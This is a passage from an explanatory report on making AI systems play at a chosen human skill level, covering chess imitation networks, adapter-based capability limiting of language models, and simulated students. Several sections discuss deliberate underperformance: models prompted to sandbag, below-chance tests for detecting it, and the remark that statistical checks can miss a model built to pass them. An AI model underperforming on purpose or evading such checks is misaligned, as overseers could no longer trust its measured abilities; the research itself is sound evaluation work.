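The effect reverses when many players make the same mistake. If 45% fall for a trap and 40% find the best move, the network falls for the trap every time, because it always plays the most likely move. It therefore avoids scattered errors but always repeats the most common ones. Whether it is too strong or too weak depends on which kind of error decides more games. At the 1100 level, scattered errors evidently do, so the network is too strong.

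The temperature setting, τ, controls how heavily a network's choice of move is weighted towards the most likely one. It usually works by raising each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the network plays moves in proportion to their original probabilities, and as τ approaches 0 the chance that it plays the most likely move approaches 1. The table gives the chance of the best move in the two positions just described. In the second position, the remaining 15% of players make some other mistake.

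| Temperature τ | Scattered errors (40% best, 30%, 30%) | Shared error (45% trap, 40% best, 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 24% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The network matches the players' success rate in both positions only at a temperature of 1. A developer could pick a lower temperature at which the network wins the right share of games, but the network would then make too few of the players' unusual mistakes and too many of their common ones.

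### The transcendence experiments

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained three networks on Lichess games, limiting the players' ratings to at most 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The networks saw only the written moves and the result of each game, without ratings or a picture of the board. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of known strength, and the researchers repeated the test at different temperatures.

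At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks played at around 1500. This put the network trained on players up to 1000 about 500 points above the best player in its training data, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 95%. The network trained on players up to 1500 did not outperform the best player in its data at any temperature.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also prove that a network cannot outdo its best teacher by sampling at a temperature of 1. If k players contribute equally to the data, a network that learns the data perfectly gives each move the average of the probabilities that the players give it. Sampling from that average is the same as picking one of the players at random for every move. If R(f) is the average quality of player f's moves, the network's quality is

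R(network) = (R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(f_k)) / k

and an average can't exceed its largest term. For a developer aiming at a human level, the equation is more useful than the limit it implies, because it puts the network's average move quality exactly at the group's. The proof assumes unlimited data and players who are equally likely to face any given position. It also concerns the quality of single moves, and a game can turn on one blunder, so equal average quality doesn't guarantee an equal rating.

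The gains from a low temperature were concentrated in a few positions. In 100 games played by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's top choice rose from 23% to 30%. These changes are modest for such a large gain in rating, so an evaluator who compared the network with people on a random sample of positions could easily miss the overshoot.

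Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest an explanation for the third network's failure to exceed its data. A player rated 1000 is roughly a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, they argue, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In common positions, players rated up to 1000 did choose a wider variety of moves than players rated up to 1500. Three networks are weak evidence of a pattern, but if the explanation is right, averaging is mainly a problem for low targets, and a network that only imitates may fall short of high ones.

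### One network for every level, tested against people

Separate networks for each band make inconsistent predictions. For example, the 1300 network may find a move that the 1400 network misses. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. This is skill conditioning, in which one trained model is given the level to play at. In 27% of sampled positions, the probability that Maia-2 gives to the correct move never falls as the rating setting goes up, compared with 1% for the original networks.

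Maia-2 puts all players rated above 2000 in one group, so it has no separate settings for the 95th and 99th percentiles. Skill conditioning also requires one network to learn from both strong and weak players. Jiao and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that Maia-2 retains much of the stronger play at its weakest settings.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues built a similar model, Allie, and tested whether it plays at the level they set. Allie started from the weights of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and trained on 91 million blitz games, which makes it an extreme case of finetuning. It represents a rating k as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000:

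e_k = γ·e_weak + (1 − γ)·e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k)/2500

For a rating of 1500, γ is 0.6. The blend lets Allie learn about a rating from games at nearby ratings, which helps when there are few games at that exact rating.

Allie also predicts how long a person would think about each move, and one version searches more when the predicted time is longer. That version tries about 50 continuations per move on average.

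Over several weeks, five systems played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands and, in each band, measured the gap between each system's performance rating and its opponents' average rating. Four of the systems adjusted to the opponent's rating, so their ideal gap would be zero in every band.

| System | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
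|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the opponent's rating) | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, temperature 1, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move, always set to 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, same amount of search for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search adapted to thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

A model that is 49 points too strong would score 57% instead of 50% against players at its target level. On a bell curve fitted to the 2020 Lichess figures, that error would move it from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, or from the 90th to about the 92nd. Part of the gap may be due to chance. If the games were spread evenly over five systems and eight bands, each estimate would be based on fewer than 200 games and have a standard error of about 25 points.

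No single method was best at every level. Against players rated 1100, Allie without search was only 34 points too strong, as the averaging explanation predicts for a temperature of 1, while adaptive search made it 96 points too strong. Against players rated 2500, the version without search was 364 points too weak, and adaptive search almost closed the gap. Search helps at this level because strong players calculate ahead, and a network that imitates their moves without calculating makes blunders that they don't.

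The Maia row also shows that the 1100 network performed at 1251 against players rated around 1100, far below the 1487 on its profile. The two figures come from different opponents at different times, and they put the network between about 150 and 390 points above the level it was trained on. A developer would want to know the size of that gap before promising that a model plays at a given percentile.

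A model can have the right rating and still make mistakes that don't seem human. Klein beat the 1100 network after it missed a basic checkmate threat that Klein thought most amateurs would have spotted. Players praised Allie for making human mistakes but also complained repeatedly about its blunders late in the game. These players knew they were facing a computer, which may have affected their judgement.

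### Successors in 2026

Newer models predict people's moves better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of moves on a test where Allie matched 55.9% and Maia-2 matched 52.0%. Maia-3 also takes the players' ratings as inputs, and its project page, Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*, says it can target any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600. But the headline results measure prediction, and better prediction doesn't show that the network plays at the rating someone sets. The code page, CSSLab's *Maia-3*, lists rating and temperature as separate settings. If a user sets the rating to 1100 and the temperature to 0, the model always plays the move it rates most likely, which is why the first Maia played above its target rating.

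*ChessMimic* goes back to a separate model for each 100-point band to try to match each level more closely, and it predicts moves better than Maia-2 in every band. *UniMaia* replaces the rating with a description in ordinary language, such as "a cautious club player". That is closer to how people would like to instruct a language model, but such a description has no agreed percentile to check the result against.

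### What carries over to language models

The averaging effect should carry over to language models, since they also learn probabilities from many people's work and have a temperature setting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gave several language models a reading test, SQuAD 2.0, and found that lower temperatures improved their scores. This supports the idea that a low temperature removes errors, though it doesn't show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text.

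The problem may be worse in expert fields than in chess, because experts know different things. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a model can outperform all its teachers when each teacher is good at a different kind of question and guesses at the rest. For example, ten virologists with different specialities might take an exam that covers those specialities equally and has four options per question. If each answers correctly in their own speciality and guesses elsewhere, each scores 32.5% on average. On any question, one virologist knows the answer and nine guess, so on average 32.5% of them choose the correct option and 22.5% choose each wrong one. A model that learns these proportions and always gives the most likely answer scores 100%, even if the developer trained it on these virologists to match their 32.5%.

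*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which language models can surpass their sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Averaging out mistakes is an example of denoising. The paper studies all three with simulated experts, so we don't yet know how much each matters for models trained on real people's writing.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 would lower the virology model's score to 32.5% for a user who asks each question once. But a user who asks the same question several hundred times and takes the most common answer will nearly always get the correct one. Temperature is therefore a weak way to limit the capability users can get from a model.

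The data would be harder to reproduce in other fields. Maia had 12 million games for each band, all by players whose skill Lichess had measured independently, and each game records every mistake and the exact position in which the player made it. Allie was trained on a whole year of Lichess blitz games, yet Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that its accuracy at predicting moves was still limited mainly by the number of human games available. No comparable archive exists for virologists or lawyers. Their published work has been through colleagues and editors, and it usually leaves out the failed attempts that would show how skilled the person was.

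Most fields also have no equivalent of games against rated opponents. Allie's developers could find out in a few weeks how far it was from its target, because thousands of people were willing to play it for fun.

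## Lowering a strong language model to a requested score

When there is no archive like Lichess's, a weaker language model can supply the training examples instead of people. Gan and colleagues train a strong model on a weaker one's answers through an adapter, then adjust the adapter's strength until the strong model reaches a requested score. This worked well on four-option reasoning questions, but the weakened model reached the lower score by making mistakes that no naturally weaker model in the study made.

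### Fitting adapter strength to a score

Gan and colleagues built a test called CapLadder, with 1,985 questions in four roughly equal parts: mathematics, programming, four-option reasoning, and tool use, where the model has to call the right software function with the right inputs. To estimate difficulty, they gave the questions to six open Qwen models, each at two temperature settings, and fitted an item response model to the twelve sets of answers, which is very few for such a fit. In a simulation of about that size, the fit put questions nearly in the right order of difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.93) but poorly estimated their discrimination, or how sharply each question separates stronger models from weaker ones (0.60). They therefore use the fit only to sort questions into easy, medium and hard. These labels describe difficulty for Qwen models rather than for people.

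The strong model is Qwen3.5-4B and the teacher is Qwen3-1.7B. The adapter's strength is the number s in the formula W + s·BA, and a developer can try many values of s without further training. Scaling a finished weight change by one number predates this study. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) treats the difference between a finetuned model's weights and the original's as something a developer can add, subtract or multiply, and chooses the multiplier on held-out data. *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026) does the same with an adapter.

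To find the right strength, Gan and colleagues split the questions into two halves and used one, the calibration half, to measure the model's reasoning accuracy at several strengths.

| Strength s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% | 67.6% | 49.8% |

They then fitted a curve that never rises as strength increases, and used it to find the strength for a requested score. A request for 60% of the model's usual score meant a target of 53.3%. That is about four-fifths of the way from 67.6% (strength 1.5) down to 49.8% (strength 2), so the strength should be about four-fifths of the way between those two strengths, or 1.90.

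The other half of the questions shows how well this works. Target calibration error is the average gap between the score requested and the score reached on questions not used for tuning:

error = (1/n) · Σ |score reached − score requested|

where n is the number of requests. A request for 80% meant a target of 71.1%, and the model scored 72.2%. The request for 60% produced 55.9% instead of 53.3%. The gaps are 1.1 and 2.6 points, and their average is the 1.9 points that Gan and colleagues report.

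This is a good result, but it comes from two requests and 245 test questions. With that many questions, a score near 72% has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the test can't distinguish a method accurate to 1 point from one accurate to 4. The choice of baseline matters about as much as this sampling error. The unmodified model scored slightly higher on the test half (90.2%), and setting the targets as fractions of that score would reduce the average gap to 0.9 points.

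The method also has a limited range. A request for 40% needed a strength just above 2, the highest on the calibration curve. A request for 20% was impossible to meet because the score did not fall below about 24% at any strength.

The error on tool use was 7.0 points, and 8.0 for a larger model with 9 billion weights. Mathematics and programming gave no single usable curve, partly because long answers hit the length limit and cut-off answers count as wrong. At high strengths the model often failed to stop writing, and doubling the limit didn't fix this. The adapter appeared to lower the programming score by about 25 points, but if every cut-off answer counts as correct, the drop is 20 points under the shorter limit and 14 under the longer one. Some of the apparent loss of programming skill may therefore have been a loss of the ability to finish answers.

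### Prompting, temperature, noise and rewards

The simplest way to lower a model's score is to prompt it for a lower one. Gan and colleagues told several models to get a given percentage of the questions right, to decide question by question which ones to miss, and always to give a complete answer in the required format. The table compares the results with the adapter's.

| Request | Claude Opus 5, prompted | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B with adapter |
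|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | about 90% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | about 90% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 89.6% | about 36% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested | not tested | 23.7% |

When asked to score 60%, Claude Opus 5 missed the target by roughly 40 points, whether 60% means 60% of the questions or 60% of the model's usual score. It ignored that request, but scored too low when asked for 40%. One likely reason is that the model saw each question in a separate conversation, so it couldn't count how many it had missed. To score 60%, it would have had to miss each question with a probability of 40%, and language models are probably not good at choosing at random like this.

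The wording of the request mattered more than the requested score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stayed at 97.6% when told to imitate a much smaller model or to answer on first instinct. When told to answer as a beginner student, it fell to 32.0%, with its answers spread fairly evenly over the four answer letters. The same instruction lowered Qwen3.5-4B only from 90.2% to 83.5%. A persona can therefore produce a large, natural-looking drop, but the developer can't choose how large it is.

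Raising the temperature lowered accuracy by at most 13.4 points. Temperature has little effect on questions where the model is confident. A model that gives one letter a probability of 99% still chooses it about 85% of the time at a temperature of 2, the highest that Gan and colleagues tried. Adding random noise to the weights changed accuracy by less than a point until the model collapsed completely, with no usable setting in between.

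Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, did no better. Gan and colleagues rewarded the model for landing near a requested accuracy. They tested three versions, which differed in how the model received the request and how strongly training held it to its original behaviour. None changed the score on reasoning or tool use by more than two points. To lower its score, the model would have had to miss questions it could answer, and it evidently did so too rarely for the reward to reinforce this. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made no difference, so the penalty wasn't what kept the score up. All three versions used the same kind of reward, and a different design might succeed.

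### The right score with the wrong mistakes

At a strength of 1.25, the limited model scored 75.3% on reasoning, close to the teacher's 73.4%. The teacher is also the weak reference, so at this strength the two models' mistakes can be compared at nearly the same score.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 95% | 62% |
| Limited model | 78% | 80% | 41% |
| Weak reference | 83% | 87% | 15% |

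(The groups leave out questions without a usable difficulty estimate, such as those that every model solved. This is why the averages are below the overall scores.)

The limited model missed easy questions as often as medium ones, and it solved far more hard questions than the weak reference. No ability level in item response theory fits this pattern. If the hard group makes up a third of the usable questions in the calibration half, it has about 57 questions, which gives the 41% a standard error of 6 or 7 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points. However, the weak reference was one of the six models whose answers determined which questions counted as hard, which probably lowered its score on them.

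The letters that the limited model chose were stranger still.

| | Accuracy | Share of answers that were D |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reference | 73.4% | 26% |
| Limited model, s = 1.25 | 75.3% | 46% |
| Limited model, s = 2 | 49.8% | 74% |
| Limited model, s = 3.5 | 22.7% | 94% |

None of the models used to measure difficulty chose any one letter more than 30% of the time. At the most extreme setting, the limited model answered D on 97% of the questions it had originally answered correctly but now got wrong. Its score at that setting mostly reflected how often D was the right answer.

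Gan and colleagues traced the effect to the scores the model computes for A, B, C and D just before it answers. At a strength of 0.5, the adapter raised the score for D by 1.14 on average and changed the others by at most 0.4. Probabilities depend exponentially on these scores, so the change multiplied D's odds against each of the other letters by about four. This mostly changed answers where the most likely letter had only a small lead. Where the answer changed, that letter had typically been about 3 times as likely as the runner-up, compared with about 150 times where the answer stayed the same.

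The shift was nearly the same for every question, so it depended little on their content. To confirm that the shift lowered the score, Gan and colleagues estimated its average on half of the questions and subtracted that average on the other half. At a strength of 2, this raised accuracy from 52.6% to 73.2%, recovering a little over half of what the model had lost.

They also shuffled the contents of the options while leaving the letters in place. If a model chose wrong statements because of their content, its answers would move with those statements to their new letters. The limited model, set for a 60% score, still answered D 66.5% of the time, while the original model and the weak reference spread their answers nearly evenly across the letters.

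The teacher didn't favour D, which made up only 22% of its answers. Gan and colleagues suggest that training produced this preference because pushing up one letter is the easiest way for a small adapter to lose accuracy, since a single change flips every close question at once. Learning which questions a weaker model would miss, and how, is much harder. They got the same result with adapters of several sizes and with adapters on only the lower or only the upper layers. When they added penalties against favouring a letter, the preference moved to a different letter. Two Llama models collapsed onto A instead of D, which suggests that the letter depends on the model and not on the answer key.

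They also tried taking the mistakes from a different source, a strong teacher that supplied wrong answers to questions the model was getting right but was supposed to miss. These answers were spread almost evenly over the letters, but the adapter trained on them collapsed to answering D sooner than the original adapter did.

Prompted models can show a similar shortcut. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) instructed three small models to underperform deliberately on questions with ten options. The instruction had little effect on two of the models. The third, Llama-3-8B, answered E or F 58% of the time. Its accuracy on physics questions whose correct answer was E was 33 percentage points higher than usual.

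In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options so that every answer moved to a new letter. Llama-3-8B chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after. But it gave the same letter to the same question only 37.3% of the time, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof of a fixed rule. The model strongly preferred a few letters overall, but the content still influenced which of them it chose for each question.

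*Bits or permutations?* (2026) recounts earlier work showing that ordinary language models also prefer certain positions, partly because of the letters themselves, so a lopsided set of answers doesn't prove that someone has limited a model. Gan and colleagues had stronger evidence because they could compare the limited model with its original version and with a weak reference.

Reading the answers one at a time didn't reveal the problem. Two annotators sorted 740 answers by kind of error, such as a wrong method or a misread question, without knowing which model had written them. On reasoning, the limited model and the weak reference made each kind of error in nearly the same proportion. For example, wrong methods accounted for 40% of the limited model's errors and 41% of the weak reference's. But these categories may be too coarse. Gan and colleagues measure differences between distributions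 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Even a deliberately sabotaged model differed from the weak reference by only 0.02 on reasoning, though by 0.21 when they included tool use.

### Tool calls and other benchmarks

On tool use, the limited Qwen model's mistakes looked much more like the weak reference's. Among calls that the original model got right, 65% of the limited model's mistakes involved one wrong input and 35% involved two, compared with 69% and 31% for the weak reference. Both mostly supplied a wrong value instead of leaving an input out. The divergence between their detailed error patterns was 0.09. The limited model also lost accuracy mainly on the harder calls.

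Gan and colleagues' explanation is that a tool call contains a function name and several inputs, so no single letter or word lowers the score across many questions. But the two parts of the test also differ in source, grading and length, and the study doesn't separate these factors. The result also comes from a single model family. When Gan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama, the teacher could do only 5.4% of the tool tasks, and even at the lightest setting the limited model's score fell from 60.5% to 11.6%. This is little evidence about whether tool skills degrade naturally in other models, but it shows that the teacher can't be too weak.

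A strength setting that produces the requested score on one benchmark doesn't reliably produce it on another. Gan and colleagues took the strength that gave 60% of normal on their reasoning questions, 1.90, and used it unchanged on two public benchmarks, BFCL for tool calls and BigCodeBench for programming. The model scored 17.4 points too high on BFCL and 11.1 too high on BigCodeBench, an average error of 14.2 points. They excluded two other benchmarks, one because the original model's answers ran over the length limit and one because the required strength was outside the range they had measured. Two benchmarks are too few to estimate a typical error.

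Adapters that improve a model have the same problem. *LatentSkill* (2026) turns written instructions into adapters for an agent that does simulated household tasks. The agent succeeded 44% of the time without the adapter, 74% at a strength of 0.6, and 23% at 1.2. A strength of 0.6 was best overall on familiar tasks, but on some types of new task it scored 13 to 22 points below the best setting for that type. Adapter strength sets how far the weights move, but its effect on skill has to be measured separately for each kind of task.

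Recalibrating on each benchmark might solve this, though Gan and colleagues didn't test it. But recalibration would work only for tasks the developer has thought to measure. If a developer sets a limit using reasoning questions and a user then asks for code, nobody knows how well the model will write it.

### What a score below chance proves

The limited model's score couldn't fall below about 24%, however strong the adapter was, because it was answering without regard to the correct option. Suppose that a share p_A of the questions has A as the correct answer, and likewise for the other letters, and that a test-taker answers A with probability q_A regardless of which option is right. The chance that both the test-taker and the answer key say A is p_A·q_A. The expected score is therefore

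E = p_A·q_A + p_B·q_B + p_C·q_C + p_D·q_D

The q's add up to 1, so E is a weighted average of the p's and can't be lower than the smallest of them. On the reasoning questions, the smallest was p_D, at 23.7%. A model that always answers D gets that score, and no other way of ignoring the correct answer does worse on average. If the answer key uses all four letters equally often, the minimum is 25%.

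A score well below this minimum shows that the answers depend on which option is correct. Psychologists have long used this reasoning to detect people who fake an impairment. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a man accused of theft who pretended to have a more severe intellectual disability than he had. Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. The probability of guessing wrong ten times in a row is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, so he must have been adding up the coins to choose the wrong set each time.

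On a short test, a guesser can fall below the expected score by luck. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) calculates that on a test with 20 questions and four options, a guesser gets 5 right on average but gets 0 or 1 right about 2.4% of the time. The paper treats scores that low as significantly worse than guessing. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.2%, or 3 of 250 questions, while someone answering without regard to the correct option would get at least 59 right on average. The probability of getting 3 or fewer that way is less than one in 10^24. Gemini's score of 12.8% is also about four standard deviations below that minimum average.

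The calculation can't establish motive. Claude and Gemini were following an instruction, and Steffens and colleagues mention equipment faults and honest systematic errors as other possible causes. A mistake in the answer key could have the same effect.

A model that doesn't know the answers can also score below chance if the wrong options are tempting. The weak reference, which was answering as well as it could, scored only 15% on the hard questions, though those questions were in the hard group partly because it had missed them. An evaluator should therefore apply the test to a whole question set, chosen without regard to the model's results on it, and should avoid sets full of trick questions.

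A score above the minimum doesn't show whether a model is underperforming on purpose. Cacioli points out that even people who fake impairment rarely score below chance. When told to underperform, none of Cacioli's three models scored below chance in any of four subjects. When told instead to pick the least likely answer, two of them scored below chance, including one that scored 2.4% in economics, where guessing would yield 10%. Those two were able to avoid correct answers, but a general instruction to do badly didn't make them do so. More generally, checks on output statistics can miss a model built to pass them.

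### Why imitating a weak teacher is a leaky cap

At a strength of 1, which applies the trained adapter unchanged, the limited model scored 82.6%. Its teacher, the weaker model whose answers it was trained on, scored only 73.4%, so Gan and colleagues had to raise the strength above 1 to bring the limited model down to the teacher's level.

OpenAI researchers had found the same effect in 2023 while working on the opposite problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had small models label examples, finetuned much larger models on those labels, and measured how much of the larger models' ability survived the bad labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

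PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the score of the same large model finetuned on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. With an extra training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. For Gan and colleagues' model at a strength of 1, taking the original model's score as the ceiling, the figure is (82.6 − 73.4) / (88.7 − 73.4), or about 60%.

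The chess network outplayed everyone in its training data by averaging out their scattered mistakes. In these experiments, by contrast, the student has more knowledge than its teacher before finetuning starts. It learns from the labels what the task is, then does the task partly with the knowledge it already had. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, support this with results from hundreds of partly trained language models. The students did better than their teachers only once pretraining had gone far enough. Researchers still disagree about the details. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations based on the student's greater capacity, on constraints during its training, and on stopping training before the student has absorbed all the teacher's errors. It then asks whether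 the student needs any such advantage at all.

For someone trying to limit a model, a high PGR is a failure. Burns and colleagues' results suggest that imitation limits a model less on tasks it already knows well. The students recovered much of the gap on ordinary language tasks, but only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not give models a clear idea of that task. If so, a student copies its teacher more closely when it lacks a clear idea of the task, and a dangerous skill learned thoroughly in pretraining would be one of the harder skills to cap this way.

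Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorize them. A method that brings a 4-billion-weight model close to its teacher's level might therefore leave a much larger model far above that level.

More data should make the cap tighter. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited labels, the student would copy its teacher perfectly and PGR would be 0. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tested this by training students on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) using a teacher's predictions. When data was limited, students larger than their teacher predicted text better than the teacher did. This advantage shrank as the data grew, until the students only matched the teacher. The study measured text prediction, not test scores, but it suggests that imitation can hold a model to its teacher's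 level if the examples cover enough of what the model might be asked.

Examples from humans are scarcer than examples from small models, but humans may be easier to imitate. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what humans will say, because so much of their training data is human writing. They regard this as a danger, since such a model might give human-level answers when its supervisors want its best ones. This tendency would help a developer who wants human-level answers, though the model could still be capable of better ones.

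### From a fraction of a score to a percentile of people

Gan and colleagues set every target as a fraction of the model's own score. Aiming at a human percentile would change only the source of the target, which would be a norm sample. The developer would still look up the required strength on the same curve. Nobody has tried this, and CapLadder has no human scores.

The measured errors suggest how accurate it might be. If people's scores on such a test had a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the invented biology test above, the standard error of 2.9 points on 245 questions would be about a quarter of a standard deviation. A model aimed at the 50th percentile could easily be at the 59th without the test revealing it. An error of 14.2 points, the average when the same setting was used on other benchmarks, would put the model at about the 88th percentile.

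The study is also small. Gan and colleagues trained models with at most 9 billion weights and used only English questions. They trained each version only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. A developer could recalibrate after every run, but would also have to recheck the mistakes, since changing the model shifted the favoured letter from D to A.

To match people, the weak reference would also have to be human instead of the small Qwen model. This is why researchers who build simulated students start from real students' answers.

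## Training a model to answer like a student of a given ability

Schools and tutoring sites record how each student answered each question, and test-makers use these records to estimate the student's ability. A developer can use the records to look up how people at the 90th percentile answered a question, including their wrong answers, and train a model to answer the same way. Few fields outside chess have such records. The student records mostly cover children answering questions on school subjects, but the steps would be the same for lawyers or virologists.

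Researchers who simulate students usually want only to learn how hard a new exam question is without first giving it to hundreds of students. Most therefore check whether the same questions are hard for simulated and real students. Fewer check whether a simulated student of a given ability gets the same score as a real student of that ability, which is what a percentile target requires.

### Asking a model to play a student

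The cheapest way to simulate a student is to ask for one in the prompt. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, tested this on 489 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. NAEP publishes the share of students who chose each option. If a share p answered correctly, Srivatsa and colleagues set the question's difficulty to

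b = log((1 − p) / p)

so a question that half the students get right has difficulty 0, and one that 20% get right has difficulty 1.39. They then estimated the ability θ of 11 language models from their answers, using the simplest form of item response theory (IRT), in which all questions have the same discrimination. Assuming that students' abilities follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a model's percentile is the share of that curve below its θ.

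The table gives the percentiles of five models before and after they were prompted to answer as an average student in the grade. Ideally, the prompt would put each model at the 50th percentile.

| Model | Maths, grade 4 | Maths, grade 8 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 86.7 → 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 98.2 → 5.2 | 77.9 → 30.2 |
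| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 99.7 → 61.8 | 68.3 → 43.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 → 58.9 | 43.5 → 49.0 | 94.3 → 67.9 | 83.9 → 55.5 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 99.8 → 75.3 | 99.7 → 93.6 | 99.9 → 24.5 | 65.1 → 58.7 |

The prompt did not affect the strongest model's performance, but it moved Qwen2.5-7B from the top of the student ranking to near the bottom. It reduced the 11 models' average distance from the 50th percentile in every grade and subject, but that distance was still 15 to 31 percentile points. LearnLM, which Google tuned for teaching, did no better than the general models.

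Mistral's apparent success in grade 8 maths, where it scored at the 49th percentile, is based on 106 questions. An ability estimate from that many questions has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the model could easily be at the 41st percentile or the 58th. Percentiles far from 50 are even less certain, because NAEP doesn't publish individual students' results, so Srivatsa and colleagues had to assume how widely abilities are spread. If the true standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 1, a model with an ability (θ) of 1.28 would be at the 80th percentile, not the 90th.

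*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of more than 20 models, using questions from the US medical licensing exam, the SAT college admission test and Cambridge English exams. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy on the medical questions fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 89.5% to 90.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that strong models can't suppress their knowledge.

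That conclusion is too broad. Li and colleagues deliberately told the models very little about what a weak student is like. The prompt that changed scores most in Srivatsa and colleagues' study was far more explicit. It told the model to consider whether an average student would get the question right and, if not, to give the most likely wrong answer. Gan and colleagues' beginner-student prompt sharply lowered GPT-5.6's score, so at least some strong models can lower their scores when asked, though not by a chosen amount.

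Role-play also fails to produce differences between students. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a large Qwen model play thousands of real students from three datasets, and compared each simulated student's accuracy with the real one's. They tried three kinds of prompt, the most detailed of which included the student's earlier results, but all three gave nearly every student in a dataset the same accuracy. Simulated accuracy was about 50% on Chinese third-grade maths, where the real students averaged 83%, and about 82% on the science section of ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, where the real students averaged 39%.

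### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the problem of asking a broadly capable model to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. Even when the model is imitating a child who hasn't learned a method, it can't forget that method on request, so its knowledge still affects the mistakes it makes on purpose. A child who ignores minus signs when dividing will do so on every such question, but a model imitating that child may ignore the sign on one question and handle it correctly on the next.

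Yuan and colleagues therefore want a simulated student to do more than score low. It should apply a misconception wherever the misconception is relevant, and its errors should follow from what the student doesn't know and stay the same when the question is reworded. On everything else it should perform at the student's level, without expert shortcuts or random answers. They also ask developers to state how they specified the student's knowledge, on a scale from E0 (not at all) to E4 (fitted to records of real learners). A prompt containing only "you are an average fourth-grader" is at E0. A percentile target needs something like E4, because only records of real people can show how people at that percentile answer.

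The paper makes an argument but reports no experiments, and the paradox explains only half of Jiang and colleagues' results. Too much knowledge would account for the simulated teenagers who were too strong, but not for the simulated eight-year-olds who were too weak. Yuan and colleagues also note in passing that nothing in a language model ties its answers to an explicit description of what the learner knows, which covers both cases. Without that tie, a role-playing model falls back on a generic idea of a student, which can be too strong or too weak.

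### Using weaker models

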